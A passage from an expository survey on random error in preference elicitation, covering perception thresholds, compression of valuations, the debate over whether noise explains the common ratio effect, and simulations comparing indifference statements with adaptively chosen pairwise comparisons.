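This is a problem for survey designers, who often aim for nearly equal pairs because those comparisons should be the most informative. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* (2009) points out that respondents may often be close to indifference, where thresholds matter. With the numbers above, a comparison at a gap of zero gives about a five-hundredth of the information it would give without a threshold, and the most informative gap is about 60 euros. The paper's model estimates how thresholds vary across people, but only from surveys that offer "indifferent" as an answer. Its tests on synthetic and real data showed that ignoring existing thresholds can cause errors in estimation and prediction.

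In an adjustment, a threshold turns the indifference point into a range. If the true gap is 160 euros and the threshold is 50, flat A feels as good as flat B at any rent for A between 1,110 and 1,210. A tenant who imagines the rent rising from 1,000 stops at 1,110, while one who imagines it falling from 1,400 stops at 1,210. Asking in both directions and taking the midpoint removes this error, but repeating the question in the same direction doesn't.

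### Pairs that are hard to compare

The size of the errors may depend on the pair. In *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, the economists Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid use a general form of this idea:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = F\big(G(A,B)\,[v(A)-v(B)]\big)$$

Here $v$ is the value of an option and $G$ is a positive number that differs from pair to pair and is small when the comparison is difficult. People still choose the better option more than half the time. But if a tenant picks the better flat 95% of the time in one pair and 70% in another, the researcher can't conclude that the first pair differs more in value.

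Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, measure how easy two lotteries are to compare by dividing the net advantage of one over the other by the total size of the differences between them. To apply the same idea to flats, suppose flat A saves a tenant commuting time worth 360 euros but costs 200 euros more in rent than flat B. The net advantage is 160 euros and the differences add up to 560, so the ratio is 0.29. If flat C is identical to A but costs 160 euros more, A's net advantage is also 160 euros, but the ratio is one because there is nothing to trade off. The tenant should never choose wrongly between A and C. Doubling every difference leaves the ratio unchanged, so in this model, as with varying tastes, larger stakes alone don't make choices more consistent.

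### Answers pulled toward the middle of the range

Adjustments can suffer from an error that has no counterpart in a single comparison. When respondents are unsure, their answers may drift toward the middle of the range they are considering. The simplest formula is

$$\text{stated value} = (1-c)\times\text{true value} + c\times\text{middle of the range}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the pull. Suppose the tenant fills in a choice list with rents for A from 800 to 1,600 euros, and $c$ is 0.2. She states 1,168 instead of 1,160, which hardly matters. But two tenants with true indifference points of 1,020 and 1,300 state 1,056 and 1,280, so the difference between them shrinks from 280 euros to 224. A fourth tenant slightly prefers B at the actual rent of 1,000, because her indifference point is 960. She states 1,008, which implies that she prefers A.

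Shubatt and Yang derive such a pull from the difficulty of the comparisons. In their model, a respondent who values a lottery starts out treating every sum that isn't obviously too high or too low as equally likely to be right. She then compares the lottery with particular sums, and learns most from those that are easy to compare with it. This narrows the range, and she states the middle of what remains. Her answer is

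$$V = v + \tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_{\text{up}} - \delta_{\text{down}})$$

where $v$ is the true value, and $\delta_{\text{up}}$ and $\delta_{\text{down}}$ are how far the remaining range extends above and below it. For a 10% chance of $30, worth perhaps $3, the range can extend up by $27 but down by only $3, so the stated value is too high on average. For a 90% chance of $30 it is too low. Economists have usually read this pattern as support for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risk, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

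Shubatt and Yang tested whether errors in valuations average out by asking 252 people to value pairs of lotteries in four ways. Both lotteries in a pair had the same average payout. In one pair, for example, the risky lottery gave a 2% chance of $30 and the safe one a 20% chance of $3. Respondents filled in choice lists, and only the measuring good changed. If errors were unbiased, all four lists should rank the lotteries in the same order. They did not:

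| What the respondent adjusted | Lottery most people valued more, when the risky one paid $30 with a 2% or 4% chance | The same, when it paid $30 with a 16% or 18% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A sum won with a 20% chance | Risky | Safe |
| A sum won with a 50% chance | Risky | Risky |
| The chance of winning $30 | Safe | Risky |
| The chance of winning $40 | Safe | Safe |

Differences between people can't easily explain these results. If each of a person's lists gives the right order at least half the time and the errors are independent, two lists should contradict each other at most half the time. For the pair with the 2% chance, 73% of respondents had one ranking in the list with a 50% chance and the opposite ranking in the list with a $40 prize. The evidence from the other two lists is weaker, because Shubatt and Yang filled in the answers that seemed obvious, such as $3 for the prize that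 makes a 20% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $3. With the larger chances of winning, the share of respondents whose 50% and $40 lists contradicted each other was close to half and statistically indistinguishable from it.

The model also implies that a researcher can reduce compression by choosing a measuring good that is easier to compare with the option being valued. A 79% chance of $30 is hard to compare with a sure sum, but easy to compare with an 80% chance of some other sum, because almost every such gamble is clearly better or clearly worse.

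### Do people choose more consistently when the gap is larger?

Almost all these models predict that a larger gap makes choices more consistent, other things being equal. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues call this a robust regularity and cite experiments going back to 1893 in which people made fewer errors on easier problems.

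In their own experiment, 115 students in Zurich chose between each of 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times, with other choices in between. In the 12 pairs used for the main tests, participants chose the same lottery all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every participant was inconsistent at least once. For comparison, a tenant with a gap of 1.6 units of noise would pick the same flat 11 times in a row about 54% of the time.

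Shubatt and Yang report that the ratio of net advantage to total differences strongly predicts how inconsistently people choose between lotteries and how unsure they say they are, so the total differences matter as well as the size of the gap.

Some people might also switch on purpose because they want a mixture of both options, and a noise model would then count their preference as error. In an experiment Adeney designed to tell these explanations apart, about 75% of observations fitted noisy choice and less than 15% fitted a preference for mixtures.

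### The common ratio effect

The common ratio effect involves two pairs of lotteries. The best-known version comes from Kahneman and Tversky in 1979:

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty pair | $3,000 for sure | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| Scaled-down pair | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

In expected utility theory, a lottery's value is the probability of winning times the utility of the prize. The scaled-down pair divides both probabilities by four, which can't change which option has the higher value, so anyone who prefers the safe option in one pair should prefer it in the other. But 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose the safe option in the certainty pair, and 65% chose the risky one in the scaled-down pair.

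Many later experiments found the same pattern. Blavatskyy and colleagues review 143 of them, and McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) reanalyse the data in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*. In the 48 experiments that used the original probabilities, the safe option's share was on average 30 percentage points higher in the certainty pair than in the scaled-down pair. In the other 95, the average difference was 19 points.

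Added errors can produce a difference like this without any violation of expected utility. For a person whose utility is the square root of the prize, the safe option's expected utility is higher by 4.2 in the certainty pair and by a quarter of that, about 1.04, in the scaled-down pair. If the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 4 in both pairs, she chooses the safe option 85% of the time in the first pair and 60% in the second. The same mechanism can produce the reverse effect. If the smaller prize were $2,000 instead of $3,000, she would prefer the risky option, but errors would lead her to choose the safe one 7% of the time in the certainty pair and 36% in the scaled-down pair.

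Varying tastes don't have this consequence. Suppose her utility is the square root of the prize on 70% of occasions and the prize itself on the other 30%. On the first kind of occasion she prefers the safe option in both pairs, and on the second she prefers the risky option in both, so she chooses the safe option 70% of the time in each pair.

In this example, errors never push one person's chance of choosing the better option below half. But errors can switch a group's majority from safe to risky, the pattern Kahneman and Tversky found. In the appendix to an early version of their paper on the effect, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) describe a population in which half the people prefer the safe option in both pairs and half prefer the risky one. If the first half choose at random in the scaled-down pair, the second half choose at random in the certainty pair, and nobody makes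 any other errors, the safe option's share is 75% in the certainty pair and 25% in the scaled-down one.

That example needs the two groups to find different pairs difficult, which can't happen if the added errors have constant size. Since the gap is smaller in the scaled-down pair, everyone should make more errors there. McGranaghan and colleagues show that under this restriction, the safe option's share in the scaled-down pair can't fall below half its share in the certainty pair. In Kahneman and Tversky's result, the share fell from 80% to 35%, slightly below the 40% limit. Added errors can therefore explain a moderate effect, but it is hard to explain the original one with them, even in a mixed population.

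### An experiment with paired valuations

To avoid this ambiguity, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, used choice lists to ask 900 online participants for pairs of indifference adjustments. In the first of each pair, participants gave the sure sum that was as good as, for example, an 80% chance of $30. The second multiplied the chances of winning both prizes by the same ratio. With a ratio of one quarter, participants gave the sum that, won with a 25% chance, was as good as a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two sums should be equal. If the common ratio effect reflects a real preference, the second should be larger. In some tasks, participants instead adjusted the larger prize while the smaller one stayed fixed.

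The experiment gave no evidence of a systematic preference in either direction on average, though individuals differed substantially. The same participants then made ordinary choices between paired lotteries. Those whose valuations showed a common ratio preference were more likely to show the common ratio effect in their choices. But people without such a preference also showed the effect, depending on how far the options were from their indifference point, as expected if noise were responsible.

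In their 2022 appendix, McGranaghan and colleagues found only six earlier studies that used valuations, and could get usable averages from just two of them, for six pairs of valuations. Four pairs differed in the direction of the common ratio effect and two in the opposite direction, mostly by small amounts. Other studies had suggested that the effect depends on the type of question. *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences* found that people's rankings of lotteries differed systematically from their pairwise choices, and concluded that the common ratio effect may to a substantial extent be an artefact of pairwise choice. Other departures from expected utility remained in the rankings. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (Schneider and Shor, 2016) also reports systematic differences between types of task.

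The 2024 experiment supports its conclusion only if errors in the two valuations don't create or hide a difference between them. McGranaghan and colleagues give a condition for each way of comparing the valuations. Comparing averages is safe if the errors are additive and average zero. Counting how often the second sum exceeds the first is safe if the errors are jointly symmetric, meaning that any pair of errors is as likely as the same pair with both signs reversed.

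### The reply from Echenique and Tserenjigmid

In April 2026, Echenique and Tserenjigmid argued that these conditions are demanding. They also objected to the noise model behind the original worry. If a model adds independent errors to the values of lotteries, the preferences a person acts on at any moment almost never satisfy expected utility, even if her underlying values do. They see varying tastes as the natural way to add noise to expected utility. In that model, a difference between the safe option's two shares is evidence against expected utility.

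The square-root example illustrates their objection to comparing averages. An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $2,560 for sure to this person. With an error of plus or minus 4 units of utility, she states $2,981 or $2,171 in the certainty task, which averages $2,576. In the scaled-down task, all the utilities are divided by four but the error stays the same size, so it moves her answer four times as far on the square-root scale. She states $4,435 or $1,197, which averages $2,816. The second average is $240 higher, which looks like a common ratio preference although she has none. McGranaghan and colleagues had proved this bias themselves in their 2022 appendix. The bias runs in the opposite direction to their own finding, since errors like these should have led them to find an effect where there was none.

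The noise model also has a strange implication in this example. When she states $4,435, she treats a 25% chance of $4,435 as no better than a 20% chance of $4,000, even though both the chance and the prize are larger. If her tastes varied instead, she would never do this, and both tasks would give the same average.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable risk attitudes and errors, an expected-utility maximiser can produce any two average valuations, provided the larger prize has more than an even chance in the certainty task. They call this result "anything goes". It shows that bias is possible, but some of the cases it covers are implausible. For example, a person with square-root utility who values an 80% chance of $30 has a theoretical maximum average valuation of $38.40. To get close to it, they must state nearly zero half the time and nearly $77 the other half, although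 the lottery can't pay more than $30. A choice list that stops at $30 would rule out the higher answer.

Counting how often each sum is larger avoids the bias in averages, but can fail if the errors in the two answers are related in an unusual way. For instance, the errors in the first and second answers might come in three equally likely pairs: −$1 and $0, $0 and +$1, or +$1 and −$1. Each answer is right on average and equally noisy, yet the second is larger two times out of three. Nobody has shown that real errors follow this pattern, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that valuation errors are symmetric, since other research has found discrepancies between valuations and choices.

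As an alternative, Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose the strong paired choice test. It counts a common ratio effect only if a majority of choices favor the safe option in the certainty pair and the risky option in the scaled-down pair. Under this test, the square-root example is consistent with expected utility, since 85% and 60% are both majorities for the safe option. The test remains valid with added errors, varying tastes and errors that depend on the pair, provided that noise doesn't reduce the better option's share below half.

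By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the choices from the 2024 experiment, the figures are both 10%.

### How far the majority test settles the matter

The test is most convincing when one person makes the same choices many times. The 143 experiments instead report the share of a group that chose each option, and McGranaghan and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that a mixed group of expected-utility maximisers can easily produce opposite majorities in the two pairs, even when the added errors have a constant size. Suppose 60% of a group prefer the safe option by 2.5 units of noise in the certainty pair, and 40% prefer the risky one by 8 units. Scaling down by a ratio of one quarter shrinks these gaps to about 0.6 and 2 units. The safe option then gets 60% of choices in the certainty pair and 45% in the scaled-down pair, so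 the test wrongly detects a common ratio effect.

Thresholds can also bias the test, even with a single person. If the square-root decision-maker doesn't notice differences below 2 units of utility, she sees that the safe option is better in the certainty pair but regards the scaled-down options as equal. If she breaks ties by choosing the larger prize, she switches every time. The test therefore also requires that people who feel indifferent split evenly between the options.

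In response to the first problem, Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that a criterion that allows for every possible mixture of people and errors can hardly ever reject expected utility. They simulated choices by people who follow prospect theory and so violate expected utility. The permissive criterion detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 simulated experiments, and the majority test detected it in 9,727. But everyone in these simulations had the same underlying preferences, which is the case most favourable to the majority test.

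Another disagreement concerns which lotteries to use. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities for a person who follows prospect theory, and only 383, or 10.5%, produced the switch from safe to risky. In all 383, the smaller prize was within about 20% of the average payout of the risky lottery. An experiment that uses a wide range of lotteries will therefore find the effect less often, even if everyone has these preferences. This could help explain why the rate fell from 41% to 10%, but it doesn't explain why the reverse effect was equally common.

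### Evidence from repeated choices and further valuations

Repeating each choice gets around the problem of mixed groups, because the researcher can look at one person at a time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues combined their 11 repetitions with response times. They counted a preference for the safe option only if, at every point in time, participants had already chosen it at least as often as the risky one:

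$$p_{\text{safe}}\,F_{\text{safe}}(t) - p_{\text{risky}}\,F_{\text{risky}}(t) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } t$$

Here $p$ is the share of choices and $F(t)$ is the fraction of those choices made within time $t$. If this holds, every noise model in a broad class that fits the data implies the same direction of preference. The class includes models with added errors, varying tastes or skewed noise, as long as the errors average zero and people decide faster when the gap is larger.

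The condition identified a preference in 89% of cases. In the three sets of common ratio lotteries, 61%, 65% and 52% of participants preferred the risky option in the scaled-down pair, compared with 9%, 12% and 14% in the certainty pair. Eleven repetitions are few for estimating the timing of choices, so some classifications may be wrong. But random choice in the scaled-down pair would have made only about half of participants appear to prefer the risky option, and the share was clearly higher in two of the three sets. This is the best evidence that noise doesn't explain the whole effect. The participants were students, and they chose between only a few sets of lotteries, at least one of which closely resembled Kahneman and Tversky's.

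Further valuations support the same conclusion. In their 2026 study, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 2,102 people to state the larger prize that would make two lotteries equally good, using 20 combinations of probability and ratio. This time the average valuations did show a common ratio preference, which became stronger as the ratio fell and disappeared at the two largest ratios. Choices by the same people led to the same conclusions, with more noise. The researchers had used pilot data to select pairs in which opposing biases would roughly cancel out. They also asked for some valuations more than once, and from these they estimated that about half the variation in valuations came from lasting differences in preference and the rest from noise.

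In the 2024 data, people overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones by about the same amount in the certainty and scaled-down tasks. Prospect theory can't easily explain this, because the weights it gives to probabilities should change when the probabilities shrink. The compression model can, because scaling down the probabilities in both lotteries leaves them equally hard to compare. For someone who cares only about average payouts, the safe and risky options in Kahneman and Tversky's certainty pair differ by $200 when their advantages are offset against each other and by $1,400 when those advantages are added up. In the scaled-down pair, the differences are $50 and $350, so the ratio is 0.14 in both pairs.

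Shubatt and Yang therefore conclude that single valuations are unreliable measures of risk attitudes, but that comparing paired valuations is still a valid test of the common ratio effect. Compression affects both answers equally, so it can't create a difference between them. It could still make a real difference smaller and harder to detect, so finding no difference in 2024 was weaker evidence than finding one in 2026. Their model combined with expected utility doesn't predict the 2026 result, which they take as a sign that the preference may be real.

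### Which data would decide between the models

By 2026, both sides had found the effect with lotteries close to the original ones. They still disagree about how much of the effect in earlier experiments was noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid assume that noise doesn't change which option the majority chooses, and that a group's majority choice can represent a shared preference. McGranaghan and colleagues don't accept the second assumption, and they assume that errors in paired valuations are similar enough to cancel out.

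The best test would have the same people choose repeatedly in both pairs while the researcher varies the smaller prize. For each person, the share of safe choices in each pair traces a curve that rises with that prize and crosses one half at some point. Under expected utility with varying tastes, the two curves should be identical. With added errors and a ratio of one quarter, they should cross one half at the same prize, but the curve for the scaled-down pair should be four times as spread out on a utility scale. If the person has a true common ratio preference, the scaled-down curve should cross one half at a higher prize. Thresholds would produce a flat stretch near the crossing point if people settle ties at random.

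The objection to valuation tests depends on errors being skewed or related across the two tasks, and having the same people value both lotteries repeatedly would show whether they are. Changing the range of the choice list would show whether answers follow the middle of the list or, as Shubatt and Yang expect, the range of sums that are hard to compare with the lottery. The data on the 143 earlier experiments already allow a third test. If the safe option's share in the scaled-down pair is less than half its share in the certainty pair by more than sampling error, no mixture of expected-utility maximisers with added errors of constant size can explain the result.

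## Simulations: indifference statements against well-chosen comparisons

In an experiment, the researcher never learns participants' true preferences, so she cannot directly measure an estimate's error. In a simulation, she invents respondents with known preferences, generates their answers from a noise model, estimates the preferences from those answers, and compares the estimates with the invented values. After a thousand repetitions, she knows the typical size of the error and whether errors tend to go in one direction.

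But the researcher has to choose how much noise to simulate. Suppose the computer adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 euros to a tenant's adjustments and 100 euros to her choices. Near indifference, one adjustment then gives as much information as about six comparisons. If the researcher swaps the two figures, one adjustment gives only about 0.4 times as much information as one comparison. Both simulations would be correct, but they wouldn't be evidence of how real tenants err.

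### A tenfold saving in sample size

Sriwastava and Reichert simulated answers to ordinary choice questions and to choice questions extended with an indifference statement. Their setting was environmental decisions, where analysts want to know which trade-offs people would accept. From the simulated answers they estimated the parameters of the value function, the formula that turns an option's features into its value. They did this for value functions of different shapes. Adding indifference statements reduced the uncertainty of the estimates by a factor of about three, or the sample needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about ten. These figures are equivalent because uncertainty falls with the square root of the sample size, and the square root of ten is about 3.2.

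Their 2022 conference abstract gives neither the size of the errors they assumed nor the results of their sensitivity analysis, in which they varied the sample size and the uncertainty ranges. The Fisher information formulas suggest what could produce a factor of ten. If both formats are equally noisy, one adjustment matches ten comparisons when the preference gap is about 2.15 units of noise, so that respondents pick the better option 98% of the time. If the options in every pair are equally good, the noise in adjustments has to be only 0.4 times the noise in comparisons. (This treats each statement as a measurement of a single gap, so it is only a rough guide to a model with several parameters.)

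Under the first explanation, the researcher could get most of the saving by showing pairs that are closer in value. Under the second, the pairs are already ideal, and the saving depends entirely on the assumption that people state amounts more accurately than they choose.

Sriwastava and Reichert acknowledge that indifference statements take more effort per question. They recommend these statements mainly when there are too few suitable respondents to recruit a larger sample, as can happen with experts in environmental management.

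### Ruling out value functions

A second argument for indifference statements comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose among options that differ in several features. One of its methods, robust ordinal regression, keeps every value function compatible with the answers so far instead of estimating a single best one.

Suppose the researcher knows only that a minute of commuting is worth between 0 and 30 euros to the tenant. If the tenant picks flat A, which costs 200 euros more and saves 30 minutes, the researcher can rule out everything below 6.67 euros. If the tenant says that she would pay up to 1,160 euros for A, the value must be 12 euros a minute. If the size of the flat also mattered, there would be two unknown numbers, and the possible combinations of their values would fill an area. A choice rules out part of this area, while an indifference statement reduces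 it to a line.

Branke, Corrente and colleagues (2015), in *Using Indifference Information in Robust Ordinal Regression*, let the decision maker propose a new option that is just as good as an existing one. They expected such statements to narrow down the possible value functions much faster than comparisons, but supported this only with a first, simple example. They also argued that people reason differently when matching options than when choosing between them, so using both kinds of answer should represent people's preferences more faithfully.

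The method narrows the possible values quickly because it treats the statement as exact. If the tenant happens to say 1,250 euros, the method keeps only 15 euros a minute and rules out the true value of 12. A choice rules out the true value only if she picks the wrong flat. A researcher with noisy respondents therefore has to treat each statement as a range, which makes the narrowing somewhat slower.

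*Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017) extends the same method in another way, by letting respondents call two options equally good if their values differ by less than a personal threshold. This third answer to a pairwise comparison doesn't require anyone to name an amount, but it can still be quite informative. If the tenant's threshold is 50 euros and she calls two flats equally good, the difference in their value to her lies between −50 and 50 euros, whereas a choice would limit it on one side only. The paper also compares rules for deciding which pair to show next, because a good rule reduces the number of questions.

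### Locating the indifference point by bisection

Comparisons perform much worse than adjustments when the researcher fixes the pairs in advance and in many of them one option is clearly preferred. Adaptive comparisons avoid this by choosing each new pair to be closer to indifference.

The simplest procedure is bisection. Suppose the researcher knows that the tenant's preference gap in favour of A is between 0 and 400 euros, and it is in fact 160. The researcher adds 200 euros to the rent of A and asks which flat she would take. She picks B, so the gap must be below 200, and the next question adds 100. Each answer halves the range, and after four answers its width is 400 divided by 16, or 25 euros. The right half of the table has the same procedure with a wrong first answer:

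| Question | Rent added to A, no errors | Choice | Range left | Rent added to A, first answer wrong | Choice | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | B | 0–200 | 200 | A | 200–400 |
| 2 | 100 | A | 100–200 | 300 | B | 200–300 |
| 3 | 150 | A | 150–200 | 250 | B | 200–250 |
| 4 | 175 | B | 150–175 | 225 | B | 200–225 |

After the wrong first answer, the tenant answers every question correctly, but the final range doesn't contain 160. Further questions would only narrow the range towards 200. A mistake at the fourth question would cause a smaller error, because the range would then be 175–200.

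Mistakes are common near indifference. If the noise in the tenant's choices has a standard deviation of 100 euros, she gets the first question wrong 34% of the time and answers all four correctly only 14% of the time. Even so, the midpoint of the final range has a root mean squared error of about 63 euros, compared with 100 euros for a single, equally noisy adjustment. Four comparisons are therefore more accurate than one adjustment here, although some of the advantage comes from assuming that the gap lies between 0 and 400 euros.

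### Choosing questions by expected information gain

Bisection treats every answer as certain. A more careful researcher keeps a probability distribution over the possible gaps, updates it after each answer, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. This is the mutual information between the answer and the unknown preference, given everything the respondent has answered so far. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which deals with tailoring vibration feedback to individual users, writes it out for normal noise:

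$$\text{gain} = h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\sigma^2}}\right)\right) - \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+\sqrt{v}\,z}{\sigma}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the researcher's beliefs about the gap between the two options on the screen, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the response noise, $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, and $z$ is a standard normal variable. The second term is the entropy that would remain if the researcher knew the gap.

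Suppose the researcher believes the tenant's gap is about 200 euros, with a standard deviation of 100, and the noise has the same standard deviation. A comparison between the original flats has an expected gain of 0.12 bits. If the researcher first adds 200 euros to the rent of A, the expected gain rises to 0.28 bits.

The gain shrinks as the researcher learns more. Once many answers have narrowed the estimate of the gap to 200 euros, give or take 10, the question with 200 euros added is still equally likely to get either answer, but its expected gain is only about 0.005 bits.

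The same calculation applies to adjustments. When the standard deviation of the beliefs is 100 euros, an adjustment with a noise ratio of one gives 0.5 bits, 1.8 times as much as the best comparison. With a noise ratio of two it gives 0.16 bits, which is less than the comparison gives. An equally noisy adjustment therefore gives less than twice as much information as a well-chosen comparison. The tenfold saving that Sriwastava and Reichert found would shrink to about that size if it came from lopsided pairs, but not if it came from assuming very precise adjustments.

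*Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes dividing each question's expected gain by the time or effort it is expected to take, and asking the question with the highest ratio. By this rule, the researcher in the example should ask for an equally noisy adjustment if it takes less than 1.8 times as much time or effort as a comparison.

The researcher also has to decide what the information should be about. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare two sets of treatment outcomes at a time and have time for only a limited number of questions. The method picks the question expected to reveal the most about a treatment's effect on a target group of patients. Questions that would only refine other parts of the clinicians' preferences get a low score.

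### How much adaptive selection saves

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items with known values. Their best method worked in rounds and chose pairs using $p(1-p)$, a simple approximation to information gain, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the first item wins. Its estimates reached a high correlation with the true values after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual approach, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 comparisons, about seven times as many, to exceed that correlation. The simulated judges declared ties up to a third of the time when two items were nearly equal, so the advantage held despite some difficulty near indifference. One drawback is that the researcher has to analyse each round before preparing the next, whereas random pairs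 can all be prepared at the start.

The seven-to-one saving can't be compared directly with the tenfold saving from indifference statements, because the two simulations used different tasks and different baselines. But it shows that much of the inefficiency of pairwise comparisons can come from the choice of pairs.

The best question also depends on whether the researcher wants to measure preferences or just find the best option. Asking about promising candidates is usually a sensible way to find the best option. But *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns that a program that always asks about the current favourite can get stuck on an option that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Only two of the earlier methods the paper reviews balance such questions against exploring uncertain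 options.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) tested this balance in 38 simulated runs, with a mathematical function in place of a person's hidden values. An even mixture of the two aims needed the fewest comparisons to reach the optimum. In a separate test with five runs, their method's final error was 44% lower than that of an established method, but both methods selected questions adaptively, so this doesn't measure the benefit of adaptive selection over random pairs. They also cite an earlier project in which researchers chose the pairs on which several models' predictions differed most, and got worse results on some tasks. Adaptive selection can evidently make results worse when the estimates of uncertainty are poor.

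In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues tested adaptive comparisons on 253 people online. About half made 16 choices between gambles, each picked to reduce the uncertainty about their attitudes to risk as much as possible. The rest filled in three choice lists with 35 rows in total. The researchers used the answers to predict how much each participant had said they would pay for eight other gambles. The adaptive choices gave significantly more accurate predictions and took about the same time, roughly three minutes.

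For choices between earlier and later payments, 20 adaptive comparisons predicted preferences as well as 75 choice-list comparisons and took significantly less time. In this part of the study, the researchers analysed both sets of answers with the same statistical model, which pools information across participants. In the gambling part, the choice lists were designed to let the researchers calculate each person's risk attitudes directly from the switching rows, so some of the gain in accuracy there may come from the statistical model rather than the questions.

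### Are the most informative pairs too hard to answer?

Adaptive selection leads to the pairs people find hardest, which are those near indifference. The formulas already allow for inconsistent answers to these pairs, but there is a problem if people answer them more noisily than the model assumes, for example because they can't notice differences below some threshold. In the earlier example with a threshold of 50 euros, the most informative gap was about 60 euros instead of zero.

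Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people are unsure both when two options are nearly identical and when they have too little in common. In their model, each person has an ideal option, and the noise in judging any other option grows with its distance from the ideal:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = F\left(\frac{D_B - D_A}{\sigma_0\sqrt{D_A^2 + D_B^2}}\right)$$

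$D_A$ and $D_B$ are the squared distances of the two options from the ideal, and $\sigma_0$ sets the overall noise. If the squared distances are 1 and 2, the fraction is $0.45/\sigma_0$. If they are 10 and 11, it falls to $0.07/\sigma_0$, although they still differ by 1. The most informative pair in this model is two options a moderate distance apart, on opposite sides of the researcher's best guess at the ideal.

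Such a pair is still close to indifference, because both options are equally far from the estimated ideal. Options can be equally good without being similar. When the researcher adds 160 euros to the rent of flat A, the tenant likes both flats equally, but they differ by 360 euros in rent and 30 minutes in commuting time. Part of the objection therefore concerns near-copies, which a researcher can avoid while staying near indifference. Thresholds in value remain a problem even for very different flats, and one remedy is to let respondents say they are indifferent.

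In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use the difficulty of a comparison as information about preferences. They show people two pairs, ask which pair is easier to compare, and then ask which option they prefer in that pair. If the tenant finds it easier to choose between A and B than between C and D, the preference gap between A and B is probably larger. They select questions by trading off how informative each one is against how easy it is to answer. However, ease also depends on how similar the options are, so it doesn't measure the preference gap alone.

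### When adaptive selection biases the estimate

The other objection is that early mistakes influence which questions come later. For the tenant whose true gap is only 20 euros, the four-question bisection between 0 and 400 euros gives an average estimate of 64 euros when the noise again has a standard deviation of 100. The average is too high because a wrong early answer can raise the estimate a lot, but errors can hardly lower it, since the lowest possible estimate is 12.5. For the tenant with a gap of 160, which is closer to the middle of the range, the average is 167.

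Much of this bias comes from keeping only the final range. When the first answer in the table was wrong, bisection put the gap at 212.5 euros, the middle of the range 200–225. Fitting the normal noise curve to all four answers instead gives a best estimate of about 168 euros, because the tenant then picked B three times in a row at prices not far above 200, which makes it likely that her first answer was a mistake. Basing each question only on earlier answers doesn't invalidate this calculation, since the researcher has those answers on record. But the estimate depends on the assumed noise, and would be about 211 euros if the researcher assumed a standard deviation of only 20 euros.

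Chang (2025), in *Comparison of Bisection-Based and Adaptive Psychophysical Methods for Eliciting Indifference Points*, simulated these problems in a longer experiment designed to measure how much people value gains and losses of money, using 12 amounts. The procedure built each question on the indifference points from earlier ones, so an error could carry over to everything that followed. Chang repeated the experiment 1,000 times for simulated respondents at each of three levels of consistency.

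When the starting range was too narrow to contain the true indifference point, bisection gave biased results at every level of respondent consistency. A fixed, wider range removed the bias for all but the least consistent respondents. For them, the narrow range did less harm than the wider one because it limited how far a wrong answer could throw off the estimate.

One alternative, accelerated stochastic approximation, raises or lowers the amount after each answer by a step that shrinks more slowly than in bisection, so later answers can correct an early mistake. It had the smallest errors when respondents were moderately or very inconsistent. Under a strict stopping rule, it needed 117 to 144 questions per indifference point, compared with seven to nine for bisection. A looser rule reduced the number it needed to 11 to 19, with similar accuracy.

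Chang also fixed the number of questions at five or ten. Five questions were usually too few to avoid bias, especially for the amounts measured last, although published experiments of this kind have used between four and seven. With ten questions, most methods were largely unbiased. Bisection was among the most accurate for consistent respondents, but no method was precise for those who answered almost at random.

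One method in Chang's simulation combines both formats by having respondents make several choices by bisection and then adjust a slider to the exact indifference point. With few questions, this method did very well for consistent respondents. But Chang had assumed that slider answers vary around the true indifference point with a standard deviation of only 20 units of money. In a real experiment by Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, which used the same stakes and the same combined method, participants gave one of the indifference points twice. From the differences between their two answers, Chang estimated a standard deviation of about 813. This is about 40 times the assumed value, although it includes noise from the choices as well as the slider. Chang warns that the slider's good performance in the simulation may be spurious.

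## Experiments on random error, consistency and prediction

Chang's warning about the slider applies to every simulation in which the researcher chooses how noisy adjustments are. A realistic noise level has to be estimated from people's answers, ideally with the same people answering both kinds of question about the same options. Hey and colleagues ran a similar experiment using choices between lotteries and three ways of stating what a lottery is worth.

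### Four ways of valuing a lottery

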